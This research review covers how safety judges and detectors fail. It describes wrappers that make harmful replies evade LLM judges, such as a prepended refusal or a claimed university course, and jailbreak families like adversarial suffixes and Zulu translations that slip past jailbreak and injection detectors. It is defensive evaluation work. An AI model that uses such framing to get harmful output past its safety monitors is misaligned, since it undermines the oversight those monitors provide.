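Zhou and colleagues tested judges that decide whether a model's reply to a harmful request is unsafe. From JailbreakBench, a public collection of attacks on language models, they took 300 replies in which the model had complied with the request and 300 in which it had refused. They then wrote nine wrappers, which are fixed passages placed before or after a reply. Six make a harmful reply sound more responsible, for example by adding a disclaimer or reflecting on ethics. The other three make a refusal sound more dangerous. A byte-level check of all 2,700 wrapped replies confirmed that the original text was intact.

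Five of the eight judges were prompted judges built on four general-purpose models, with GPT-4o-mini used twice under different grading instructions. Two were guard models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which developers train specifically for moderation. The last was a simple keyword rule. All eight return verdicts rather than scores.

Zhou and colleagues measured each wrapper's effect by its flip rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the wrapper is added. To distinguish the wrapper's effect from chance variation, they had most of the judges score each unwrapped reply three times and called the share of replies with differing verdicts the noise floor. Llama Guard 4's service did not allow this, so its floor comes from repeated scoring of wrapped replies. The judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output repeatable, but every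 language-model judge had a noise floor above zero.

The table gives the flip rates for three of the wrappers on harmful replies.

| Judge | Noise floor | Ethical reflection | Claimed university course | Short refusal placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
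| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most wrappers had little effect on most judges, and the two judges with large failures were vulnerable to different wrappers. A short refusal placed before the harmful text misled GPT-4o-mini, and the 95% interval for its flip rate was 15.0% to 24.0%. Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to a claim that the material was for a university course. No wrapper moved gpt-oss-safeguard-20b by more than 1.2%, which is below its noise floor, so a guard model can be robust to this kind of change.

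The published counts show how a wrapper changes the detection rate, which flip rates don't show directly because they count only new errors. Without a wrapper, GPT-4o-mini flagged 291 of the 300 harmful replies, a detection rate of 97.0%. The short refusal turned 58 detections into misses and two misses into detections, which left 235, or 78.3%. Llama Guard 4 started at 92.3%. Its detection rate fell to 81.3% with the university claim but rose to 97.7% with a moralising warning at the end. The warning turned 16 misses into detections and had a flip rate of zero. Llama Guard 4's detection rate on the same replies therefore varied by 16 percentage points depending on the added passage.

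The large effects persisted when the scoring was repeated. Zhou and colleagues also scored the wrapped replies three times and took the majority verdict, which lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. For Llama Guard 4 and the university claim, 11.9% of the correct verdicts flipped in all three repeats.

The noise floor is a strict test because noise alone should produce flips at only about a third of that rate. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on a reply with probability p, independently each time. The chance that three verdicts are not all the same, which the noise floor measures, is 3p(1 − p), while the chance of a flip from a correct verdict to a wrong one is p(1 − p). DeepSeek's floor is 4.8%, so noise alone should produce a flip rate of roughly 1.6%, but the rate is 3.5% for two of the wrappers. Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about DeepSeek because its flip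 rates are all below its floor. The counts could reflect a real effect, with ten detections lost and two or three gained for each of these two wrappers, but neither result is significant after correction for testing nine wrappers.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the same replies under two sets of instructions. Under the general instructions, a reply that begins by refusing and then supplies harmful detail already counted as unsafe. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content reduced the flip rate for the short refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. Since only the instructions changed, they must account for the difference.

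False alarms on refusals changed much less, and no language-model judge had a flip rate above 2.3% for refusals. But Zhou and colleagues never applied the same wrapper to both harmful replies and refusals, so they did not measure how the short refusal or the university claim affects false alarms. The experiment therefore cannot show whether these wrappers make a judge more lenient towards all replies or only make harmful replies harder to tell from refusals.

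The judges also disagreed about the unwrapped replies. All eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of them, and they ranked different models as the safest. For most judges, resampling the replies was enough to change which model ranked first, so Zhou and colleagues could not attribute any change in the models' safety ranking to the wrappers.

The study used older, cheaper models as judges and no frontier models, and about 60% of the replies broke off mid-sentence. Two annotators checked 145 items, though one was an author and the other saw only 40 of the items. They agreed that the wrapper had left the content unchanged in every item. They confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the benchmark had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained harmful material.

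### When a wrapper adds a claim

Some wrappers arguably change more than format. A reply that begins with a refusal asserts something the original did not, and a claim about a university course gives a reason for providing the material. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated five tone-only wrappers, which add commentary but no new claim, from four that add a claim. On average, tone-only wrappers flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while claim-adding wrappers flipped 6.2% and 5.3%.

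Whether the added claim counts as content depends on what the judge has to decide. GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether the reply contained operationally useful harmful detail. Adding a refusal or a claim about a course does not change whether that detail is there, so the wrapper is format here and the changed verdict is an error. If a moderation policy allowed certain material for authorised training, a judge might reasonably change its verdict because of the course, although an unsupported sentence would still be weak evidence that the course exists.

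The objection does not apply to the tone-only wrappers, but the evidence for them is weaker. Their largest effect was the 4.8% for ethical reflection on GPT-4o-mini, where 14 detections became misses and five misses became detections. That imbalance could be chance, particularly after testing nine wrappers. More verdicts changed than between repeated runs of the judge on the same replies, so the wrapper probably affected some verdicts, but it is less clear that it reduced detections overall. All the large losses of detection in this study came from wrappers that add a claim.

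### Detectors that learned file compression

Detectors of AI-generated images offer a closer parallel to PIGuard's reaction to markup. Developers often train them on GenImage, a data set that stores real photographs as JPEG files and generated images as PNG files. JPEG compression leaves faint traces, so a detector can do well on this data by treating images with those traces as real.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether detectors had learned this shortcut. They took real photographs of faces stored as PNG files and compressed them to different degrees. A detector trained on GenImage wrongly classified 19.55% of the uncompressed photographs as generated. The FPR fell to 5.16% at a JPEG quality of 95, where compression is hard to see, and to zero at a quality of 60. Compression could not have caused this drop by erasing a generator's traces, because real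 photographs have none. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data, average accuracy across generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

Different kinds of compression can shift error rates in opposite directions. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that ordinary JPEG lowered the scores of fake images below a fixed threshold, so detectors missed them. JPEG AI, a newer format that compresses images with a neural network, led detectors to classify images as synthetic.

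A biased test set can also distort the measured effect of format, even for a detector that was not trained on such images. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector's AUROC on GenImage. Correcting for the difference in file format changed this trend but left the ranking of the image generators unchanged. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the file header alone distinguished every real image from every synthetic one. One detector had an AUROC of 0.9961 on these images, and the paper concludes that it is impossible to determine how much of that score came from compression.

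### A missed target without a change of format

A measured FPR above its target doesn't by itself show that a format change caused it. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested detectors that look for an invisible signal embedded in an image. They set thresholds for a 1% FPR on unmarked images that were either unaltered or altered in one of seven ways, such as blurring or JPEG compression. On 500 new unmarked images, five of the detectors had average FPRs between 1.7% and 3.4%.

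The high FPRs came from calibration sets of only 100 images each, not from the distortions, since each threshold was set on images with the same distortion as the test images. Lee and Cho set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, which for 100 images lies just above the second-highest score. The expected FPR there is 2/101, or about 2%. The conformal rule would have used the highest score instead. Two other methods tested 100 watermark keys on each of the same number of images, which gave them 10,000 scores, and their FPRs were 0.8% and 1.0%. When Lee and Cho set the thresholds on 500 images, all seven methods had FPRs between 0.8% and 1.2%.

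The rule for deciding when a watermark reading counts as a detection can matter even more. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) found that TrustMark's built-in detector, in every version of the watermark, reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. They recommend checking for the specific message the watermark should carry. They also found that some watermark bits changed when the same software ran on a different type of processor, because the two processors converted colours differently. An operator who measures the noise floor on only one machine would miss this variation.

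### From a paired effect to an error rate in service

A paired comparison avoids the calibration problem because it applies the same threshold to both versions of a text. If the error rates differ by more than the detector's own noise, the change of format caused the difference. But the experimenter chooses how many texts appear in each format, so the result doesn't show how common each format will be when the detector is in use.

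The overall FPR is a weighted average,

FPR = Σ w_f × FPR_f, summed over the formats f,

where w_f is the share of harmless traffic in format f. For PIGuard on README files, the FPR was 24.6% with markup and 5.6% without. If a service receives similar text and a share w of it has markup, the overall FPR is 5.6% + 19.0% × w. This gives 7.5% if a tenth of the text has markup and 22.7% if nine-tenths does. The experiment supplies the two rates, but the operator has to get w from the service's own traffic.

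The rates may also depend on the content. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the short refusal flipped 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 28 correct verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 on malware. It flipped 39% of correct verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, and 8% of those on replies from GPT-4. The 19.9% average is therefore specific to their collection, which they balanced across four models and ten kinds of harm. Liu expects the absolute FPRs to differ in real agents too, because web pages, long documents and live software return messier text than the simulated tools.

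## How much depends on the wording of the detector's own instructions?

A prompted judge receives its instructions and the text it screens as one sequence of tokens, so its verdict depends on both. Rewording the instructions therefore changes the detector, and any threshold or error rate measured under the old wording may no longer hold. For example, content-only instructions made GPT-4o-mini much harder to mislead with an added refusal.

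Some changes to a detector's instructions are meant to move its operating point. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), for example, tests judges under a strict policy, which tells them to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and a lenient one, which tells them to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. The risk comes from edits that an operator expects to make no difference, such as tidying a sentence or asking for JSON instead of a single word.

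### Reading a score from the answer

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An operator can ask for a one-token answer, U for unsafe or S for safe, and turn the two logits into a score:

p = exp(ℓ_U) / (exp(ℓ_U) + exp(ℓ_S)).

Weng, Li and Martin (2026) apply this formula to seven models in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*. The score depends only on the two tokens' logits and is 0.5 when they are equal.

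Ignoring the other tokens can hide a serious error. Suppose a model gives 99.6% of its probability to a line break, 0.3% to U and 0.1% to S. The score is 0.75, although the model had only a 0.4% chance of giving a verdict at that position. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard model that wrote two line breaks before its verdict. Reading the labels at the first position gave a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. The paper's remedy is to report the total probability of the two labels and to treat a value well below 1 as a format failure. An operator who changes the answer format should repeat this check, because the verdict may have moved to another position.

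### Answers that software cannot parse

Many judges write out their answer, often as a JSON record, and software then extracts the verdict. If the extraction fails, the operator needs a rule for whether to treat the input as safe or unsafe. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90% on the answers that software can parse, and 5% of answers are unparseable for harmless and harmful inputs alike. Treating the inputs with unparseable answers as unsafe raises the FPR to just under 6% and the detection rate to 90.5%. Treating them as safe leaves the FPR at about 1% but lowers the detection rate to 85.5%.

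*PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops confidential data from reaching coding agents, fails closed: it blocks the prompt after a timeout, a network error, invalid JSON or an unrecognised verdict. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. That may be right for a small team, but a slow server or a new model that adds a preamble to its output can then raise the FPR even if the judge's classification of the text stays the same.

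Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how often such failures occur. The study used question-answering benchmarks, so it gives no error rates for safety detectors, but parsing works the same way. Mehta gave four models the same questions with five sets of formatting instructions and collected 140,000 answers in total. The JSON instructions forbade Markdown, yet 85.3% of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 opened with a code fence, Markdown's marker for code. Only 2.8% of its answers were parseable, and its accuracy was 0.7%. A safety judge that failed this often would flag at least 97% of its inputs if unparseable answers counted as flags, and at most 3% if they counted as passes.

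Format affected other models much less. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B differed by 2.4 percentage points on average between the best and worst formats, compared with 76.3 points for Phi-4. Across all combinations of model, task and format, the correlation between accuracy and the share of parseable answers was 0.825. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because Mehta counted every unparseable answer as wrong. Mehta also capped answers at 24 tokens, which is very short for the format that asked for reasoning before the answer.

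The parser is therefore also part of the detector. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) strips code fences and takes the first JSON object it finds, which would recover many answers that a strict parser rejects. Mehta suggests forcing the model to produce valid output during generation, but did not test this.

### The same policy in other words

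*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) posed each item as a question with two options, (A) to flag the content and (B) to leave it. Four older open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged the same items under a paraphrased policy and, separately, with the two letters swapped. The models picked the more probable letter, so the threshold stayed at 0.5. Software failed to parse only two of 8,388 answers in the main experiment, so parsing problems explain little of the results. Each cell of the table gives the FPR followed by the detection rate.

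| Model and test set | Original | Paraphrased policy | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 100% | 49% / 99% | 33% / 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildGuard | 68% / 79% | 45% / 76% | 36% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 100% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 94% | 30% / 94% | 4% / 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 20% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 98% |

XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, alongside truly unsafe ones. Under the original wording, Llama flagged nearly all of both. The paraphrase halved its FPR and barely reduced its detections. For Qwen and Gemma, the paraphrase changed the FPR by at most five percentage points on any of the three test sets, which is only a few items because each set has about 100 harmless ones.

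Swapping the letters had a larger effect. OLMo went from flagging almost nothing on Ethics, a set of descriptions of moral and immoral acts, to flagging almost everything, because it mostly answered (B) whichever verdict (B) stood for. Hu calls this answer-position bias. Gemma had it too, but toward (A). For these models, reordering the two options in a prompt acted as a change of threshold, though a developer would probably not think of it that way.

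### Twelve prompts for one judge

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected the replies of six models to 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged every reply under twelve prompts, which all contained the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

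Across the twelve judge prompts, the share of DeepSeek V3's replies called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points. Rewording alone accounted for most of that spread. Among the three prompts that asked for a claim-by-claim assessment by an expert, the share ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. The prompt with the lowest share introduced the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment", and the one with the highest as "a seasoned content safety specialist". Averaged over the six models, the spread was 13.4 points across all twelve prompts and 10.8 points within the most variable group of reworded prompts.

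These figures are changes in verdict rates. Zhang had no correct labels for the replies, so nobody can tell whether the stricter prompts caught more harmful replies or raised more false alarms. The judge also had no threshold set for a target FPR. The study shows that reworded prompts can give very different operating points, but it doesn't establish the true and false positive rates at any of them.

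The effect was also concentrated in requests about copyrighted text, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Cybercrime varied by 3.5 points, and harassment did not vary at all because the judge never marked a reply as harmful. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the overall share varied. People can disagree about whether a loose paraphrase of a song is harmful, and the judge's answer may depend on the prompt's wording.

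Zhang excluded the 4.6% of judgments that software could not parse. The judge labeled about the same share of GPT-4.1's replies harmful, so how unparseable judgments are counted matters a good deal for a fairly safe model. Counting them as harmful widened GPT-4.1's spread from 2.1 to 5.5 points. The same check is hard to interpret for GLM-5, because its spread with those judgments excluded is 6.4 points in the check but 18.6 points in the main results.

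### One wording or an average of fifteen

If no single wording is clearly right, an operator could ask the question in several ways and average the scores. Weng and colleagues tested this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, using fifteen prompts that all asked for U or S as the first token. For a given input, the standard deviation of the score across prompts averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the data. The maximum possible is about 0.5. Some prompts allowed an explanation after the label, but 87% of the variance arose among prompts with the same output rules.

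Weng and colleagues set each threshold on training data from UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images. They chose the threshold that caught the most unsafe inputs with an FPR of at most 5%, then applied it unchanged to UnsafeBench's test data and to a second collection, HoliSafe-Bench. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Score | UnsafeBench FPR | UnsafeBench detection | HoliSafe-Bench FPR | HoliSafe-Bench detection |
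|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| Prompt with the best probabilities | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Prompt with the most detections at 5% FPR | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |

The realised rate stayed near the 5% target on new data from the same collection but more than tripled on HoliSafe-Bench. Rewording did not cause the increase, because each threshold was used with the same prompt or average it was set for. HoliSafe-Bench pairs each image with a text query, so the inputs, the task and the corresponding phrases in the prompts all changed together. Weng and colleagues did not apply a threshold set under one wording to scores from another, which is what an operator does by editing a prompt without resetting the threshold.

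The averages hide failures in both directions. With the prompt chosen for detections, Qwen3-VL-30B flagged too much on HoliSafe-Bench, with an FPR of 30.5%. Llama 3.2 flagged too little. Its detection rate fell from 31.5% on UnsafeBench to 6.6%, and its FPR fell to 1.1%. Realised rates also exceeded stricter targets by a larger multiple, as would be expected from a shift in normally distributed scores. For the average of fifteen prompts, targets of 1%, 5% and 10% became realised rates of 5.3%, 17.4% and 26.7%.

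The low detection rate in the table's middle row comes largely from two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3. Weng and colleagues selected the prompt for that row by negative log-likelihood, which scores predicted probabilities and penalises confident mistakes heavily. For these two models, this method selected a prompt whose mistakes were less confident but far more numerous. Its AUROC on the training data was 0.43 for one model and 0.37 for the other, worse than chance, while each of the other fourteen prompts had an AUROC above 0.7.

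Averaging protects against such accidents, since replacing one of fifteen prompts can move the average score by at most a fifteenth. Whether averaging also improves detection is less clear. On UnsafeBench, the single prompt chosen for detections matched the average while using one query per input instead of fifteen. On HoliSafe-Bench, the average caught more than the single prompt at an equal FPR of 5% or 10%, but less at 1%, which is closer to the rates operators need.

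### Why better probabilities did not keep the false-alarm budget

Weng and colleagues also used labelled UnsafeBench data to adjust the scores to work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the inputs scored 0.8 should be unsafe. The adjustment made the probabilities more accurate on both collections, but the FPR on HoliSafe-Bench was still 17.4% for the adjusted average and 19.5% for an adjusted single prompt.

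The adjustment could hardly have changed the FPR for the average. It was a smooth rising curve for all seven models, so it kept the inputs in the same order. A threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on the training data therefore flags the same inputs before and after the adjustment. Hu made a similar adjustment, which reduced the error in the probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict.

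Even perfectly accurate probabilities would not keep the FPR constant when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a detector gives every input a score of either 0.1 or 0.8 and flags those at 0.8. Exactly 10% of the inputs scored 0.1 are unsafe, as are 80% of those scored 0.8. If 900 inputs score 0.1 and 100 score 0.8, the detector flags 20 of the 830 safe inputs, an FPR of 2.4%. If 500 inputs have each score, the probabilities are just as accurate, but the detector flags 100 of the 550 safe inputs, an FPR of 18.2%.

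### Monitors that rewording does not disturb

Some judges are much steadier. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two recent open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, increasingly detailed moderation policies. On randomly chosen posts, 95% and 96% of the verdicts were the same at every level of detail. This is reassuring for a moderator that flags a large share of posts, but changes in 4% or 5% of verdicts could matter a great deal for a detector meant to flag 1%.

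Training can reduce the sensitivity further. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 models to answer classification questions with a single token, 1 or 0, and used the probability of 1 relative to 0 as the score. After training with one prompt, the monitor performed just as well with a paraphrase of it, or when it had to answer "yes" or "no" instead. This is the clearest evidence that sensitivity to wording is avoidable. However, they measured performance by AUROC, which doesn't change if all the scores shift by the same amount. They also report that the trained model's scores for individual inputs agreed better between the two answer formats than the original model's did. This is more relevant to a detector with a fixed threshold, but they did not measure the FPR at a fixed threshold.

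Part of a trained monitor's steadiness may come from being less sensitive to its instructions. Martin and Roger took a monitor trained on requests for help with cyberattacks and asked it whether the user was French. It still answered "yes" to the harmful requests, although the untrained model had answered the question correctly. An operator who edited such a monitor's prompt to tighten the policy might see no change. Further training on general instructions largely corrected the problem but slightly reduced performance on the original task.

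## What happens to a fixed threshold when users change what they send?

Format experiments hold the content of a message fixed, whereas in traffic drift, topic, length, language, tone and layout change together. No message sent before the change has an exact counterpart after it. An operator can measure a rise in the false positive rate but will struggle to trace it to any one property of the text.

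Drift takes several forms. A launch in a new country brings users who write in another language. People who come to rely on a chatbot paste in whole documents and hold longer conversations. Agents send text that no person typed, such as error logs and replies from other agents. As with formats, the overall FPR depends on each group's FPR and its share of the harmless traffic.

### How subject and length move the scores

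The type of task alone can make a harmless text look suspicious. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and switches on with a trigger. The detector measures how often the model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller draft model, and treats a low acceptance rate as suspicious. Structured tasks such as maths and coding leave few plausible continuations, so the two models usually agree. A summary can continue in many ways, so acceptance rates for harmless summaries are lower and more varied. A threshold suited to maths problems can therefore flag harmless summaries, even though the detector still ranks inputs fairly well on summaries (AUROC 0.874).

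Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, measured how often a probe for memorised training text fires on different kinds of text. They set its threshold to fire on 10% of token positions in the Pile, a large public text collection. It fired on 10.1% of positions in new text from the Pile, 11.3% in long passages, 12.7% in chat instructions, 5.7% in maths word problems and 3.8% in answers full of numbers. These are shares of positions, not false-positive rates, and the probe is not a safety detector. The differences are modest, but they would probably be proportionally larger at a target stricter than 10%.

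A judge's token limit can fail in the same way as its threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, capped the output of OpenAI's o3, whose hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. Half of the simple harmless requests produced a valid score at a cap of 46 tokens, while harmful requests with an attack suffix needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. Below those caps, o3 often returned nothing, and the software recorded a default score. Leong did not separate the effects of harmfulness, length and suffix, but a cap that suits short, simple requests may be too low for others.

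### From curated instructions to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold on curated data and then opens the service to the public. They calibrated each threshold to a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that real users sent to chatbots.

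Four of the detectors use the model's internals to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to act against its safety training. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious, and flags unusual patterns. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how a prompt would change the model's weights in training, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe. The baseline, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable stretches of the text are under a language model.

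The table gives the realised rates on ToxicChat for four chat models.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's rates were 2.3 to 5.4 times the target. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with a calibration set of 200 prompts, chance would push a measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. In the table, 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the target. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 was barely over, at 5.2%.

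The size of the calibration set does not explain the gap. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. A few suspicious messages did not cause the excess on WildChat either, since removing those with explicit jailbreak phrases changed little. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

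Familiarity with Dolly prompts explains part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts, which were also the probe's training data. The calibration prompts were other Dolly prompts, and they scored lower than real users' messages, so the threshold was too low for those messages. MTK is especially prone to this error because it measures how unusual a prompt is, and harmless prompts can be unusual too. But familiarity can't explain the results for perplexity, which uses no reference prompts and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. The experiment did not vary topic, length and style separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

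Much of the detectors' apparent success at catching attacks came from thresholds that allowed extra false alarms. With thresholds reset on ToxicChat prompts, the linear probe's detection rate, averaged over the four models, fell from 84% to 57%, and GradSafe's fell from 78% to 53%. MTK's rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. HiddenDetect's old threshold on Mistral had been too high, so its detection rate rose, but only from 3.7% to 9.4%. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model, averaged over the twelve jailbreak families tested.

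These rates may not fully generalise, because the study used older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and adapted some detectors from their released versions. WildChat's harmless labels come from an automatic process, so some of the apparent false alarms there may have been correct.

### An AUROC above 0.9 with almost no detections

The detectors almost never caught some families of attack, which is not visible in the averages. SAA jailbreaks place a harmful request in a fixed template and add an adversarial suffix, a string chosen to make the model comply. The table shows MTK's results for SAA with the threshold reset on ToxicChat for a 5% FPR.

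| Model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% |

An attack adds to the AUROC for every harmless prompt it outscores, but a threshold set for a 5% FPR flags it only if it outscores about 95% of them. Suppose all the attacks in a family had the same score, higher than the scores of exactly 94% of harmless prompts. The AUROC would be 0.94, but that threshold would miss every attack. A threshold set for a 7% FPR would catch them all.

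SAA on Llama-2 came close to this extreme. MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks at a realised FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. If the harmful and harmless scores had followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would have given a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% FPR. The low rate on Llama-2 is therefore partly due to where the threshold happened to fall. On Llama-3 the misses were more stable.

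The released SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request, which might have explained why their scores cluster. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new prompts with different requests, but MTK still caught only 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% without the suffix. HiddenDetect instead failed on Llama-3 because it ranked most SAA prompts below most harmless ones (AUROC 0.09), so no useful threshold existed.

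Other families showed the same pattern. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one family of 50 or more attacks had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher and a detection rate below 20%. Nine of these pairings remain without SAA, and in eight of the nine, prompts translated into Zulu were one such family.

An operator might respond to new traffic by updating MTK's reference prompts, but that changes the detector as well as the threshold. With the test prompts held fixed, redrawing the references moved the detection rate for SAA on Mistral anywhere between 0% and 100%. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling SAA raised its detection rate from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered both the SAA detection rate and the average for the other families.

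### Harmless text that borrows the vocabulary of attacks

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) studied how different kinds of text affect injection detectors. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on unseen prompts from the same collections and on three new test sets. They also tested ProtectAI v2 without retraining it. This is the classifier that flagged two-thirds of harmless τ-bench outputs in Liu's comparison. The table gives detection rates at a 5% FPR, averaged over three random splits of the training collections.

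| Detector | Same collections | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless lookalikes | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

Akinrele and Gowda trained two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as classifiers. The third detector, a logistic regression on word frequencies, did better than RoBERTa on the lookalikes, which are harmless prompts that contain typical attack words such as "ignore" and "system". ProtectAI v2 had the highest detection rate of the four on the standard benchmark but a rate near zero on the lookalikes. Adding hand-written flags for attack phrases to the word frequencies cut detection on the lookalikes from 54.5% to 4.7%, probably because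 the flags matched the same phrases in harmless text.

Akinrele and Gowda read these figures off each test set's own ROC curve, so every column uses a different threshold, and the figures do not show how a fixed threshold would perform. They show the detection that remains after an operator has reset the threshold perfectly for the new text. Most of the loss in the table therefore occurs because the detector's scores separate the two classes less well. At a stricter FPR of 1%, RoBERTa's detection rate fell from 55.1% on the familiar collections to 10.0% on the standard benchmark.

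The familiar test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% FPR allows two false alarms. Results on the lookalikes were also unstable. DeBERTa's 60.0% has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three training splits, so retraining a detector on a different sample from the same collections can change its strict operating point as much as a change in traffic does.

### Agents that quote one another

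When a detector screens a model's replies, drift can come from changes in what users ask the model to write. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested DonkeyRail, a classifier meant to stop prompt injections from copying themselves between email agents. DonkeyRail measures how much the wording of an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent has just read, and raises an alarm when the overlap is high.

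Two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies for calibration and another 192 for testing. The requests were divided equally among plain acknowledgements, verbatim quotations, paraphrases and reuse of a template. For each model, Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which would normally leave three false alarms among the calibration replies, or 1.6%. There were none for either model, which means the four highest scores were tied.

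On the test replies, the classifier raised 15 false alarms for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%). The test used new request templates and new formats for the source records. Xiao cautions that because both changed at once, the false alarms can't be attributed to either change alone. An earlier run with shared templates produced no false alarms at the calibrated threshold. This is consistent with the new templates causing the false alarms, but the harmless replies in that run also differed in other ways.

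The calibrated threshold also eliminated nearly all detections. Luna produced 19 replies that carried a working injection through two later agents. The classifier caught 11 of them at its default threshold of 0.5 and one at the calibrated threshold.

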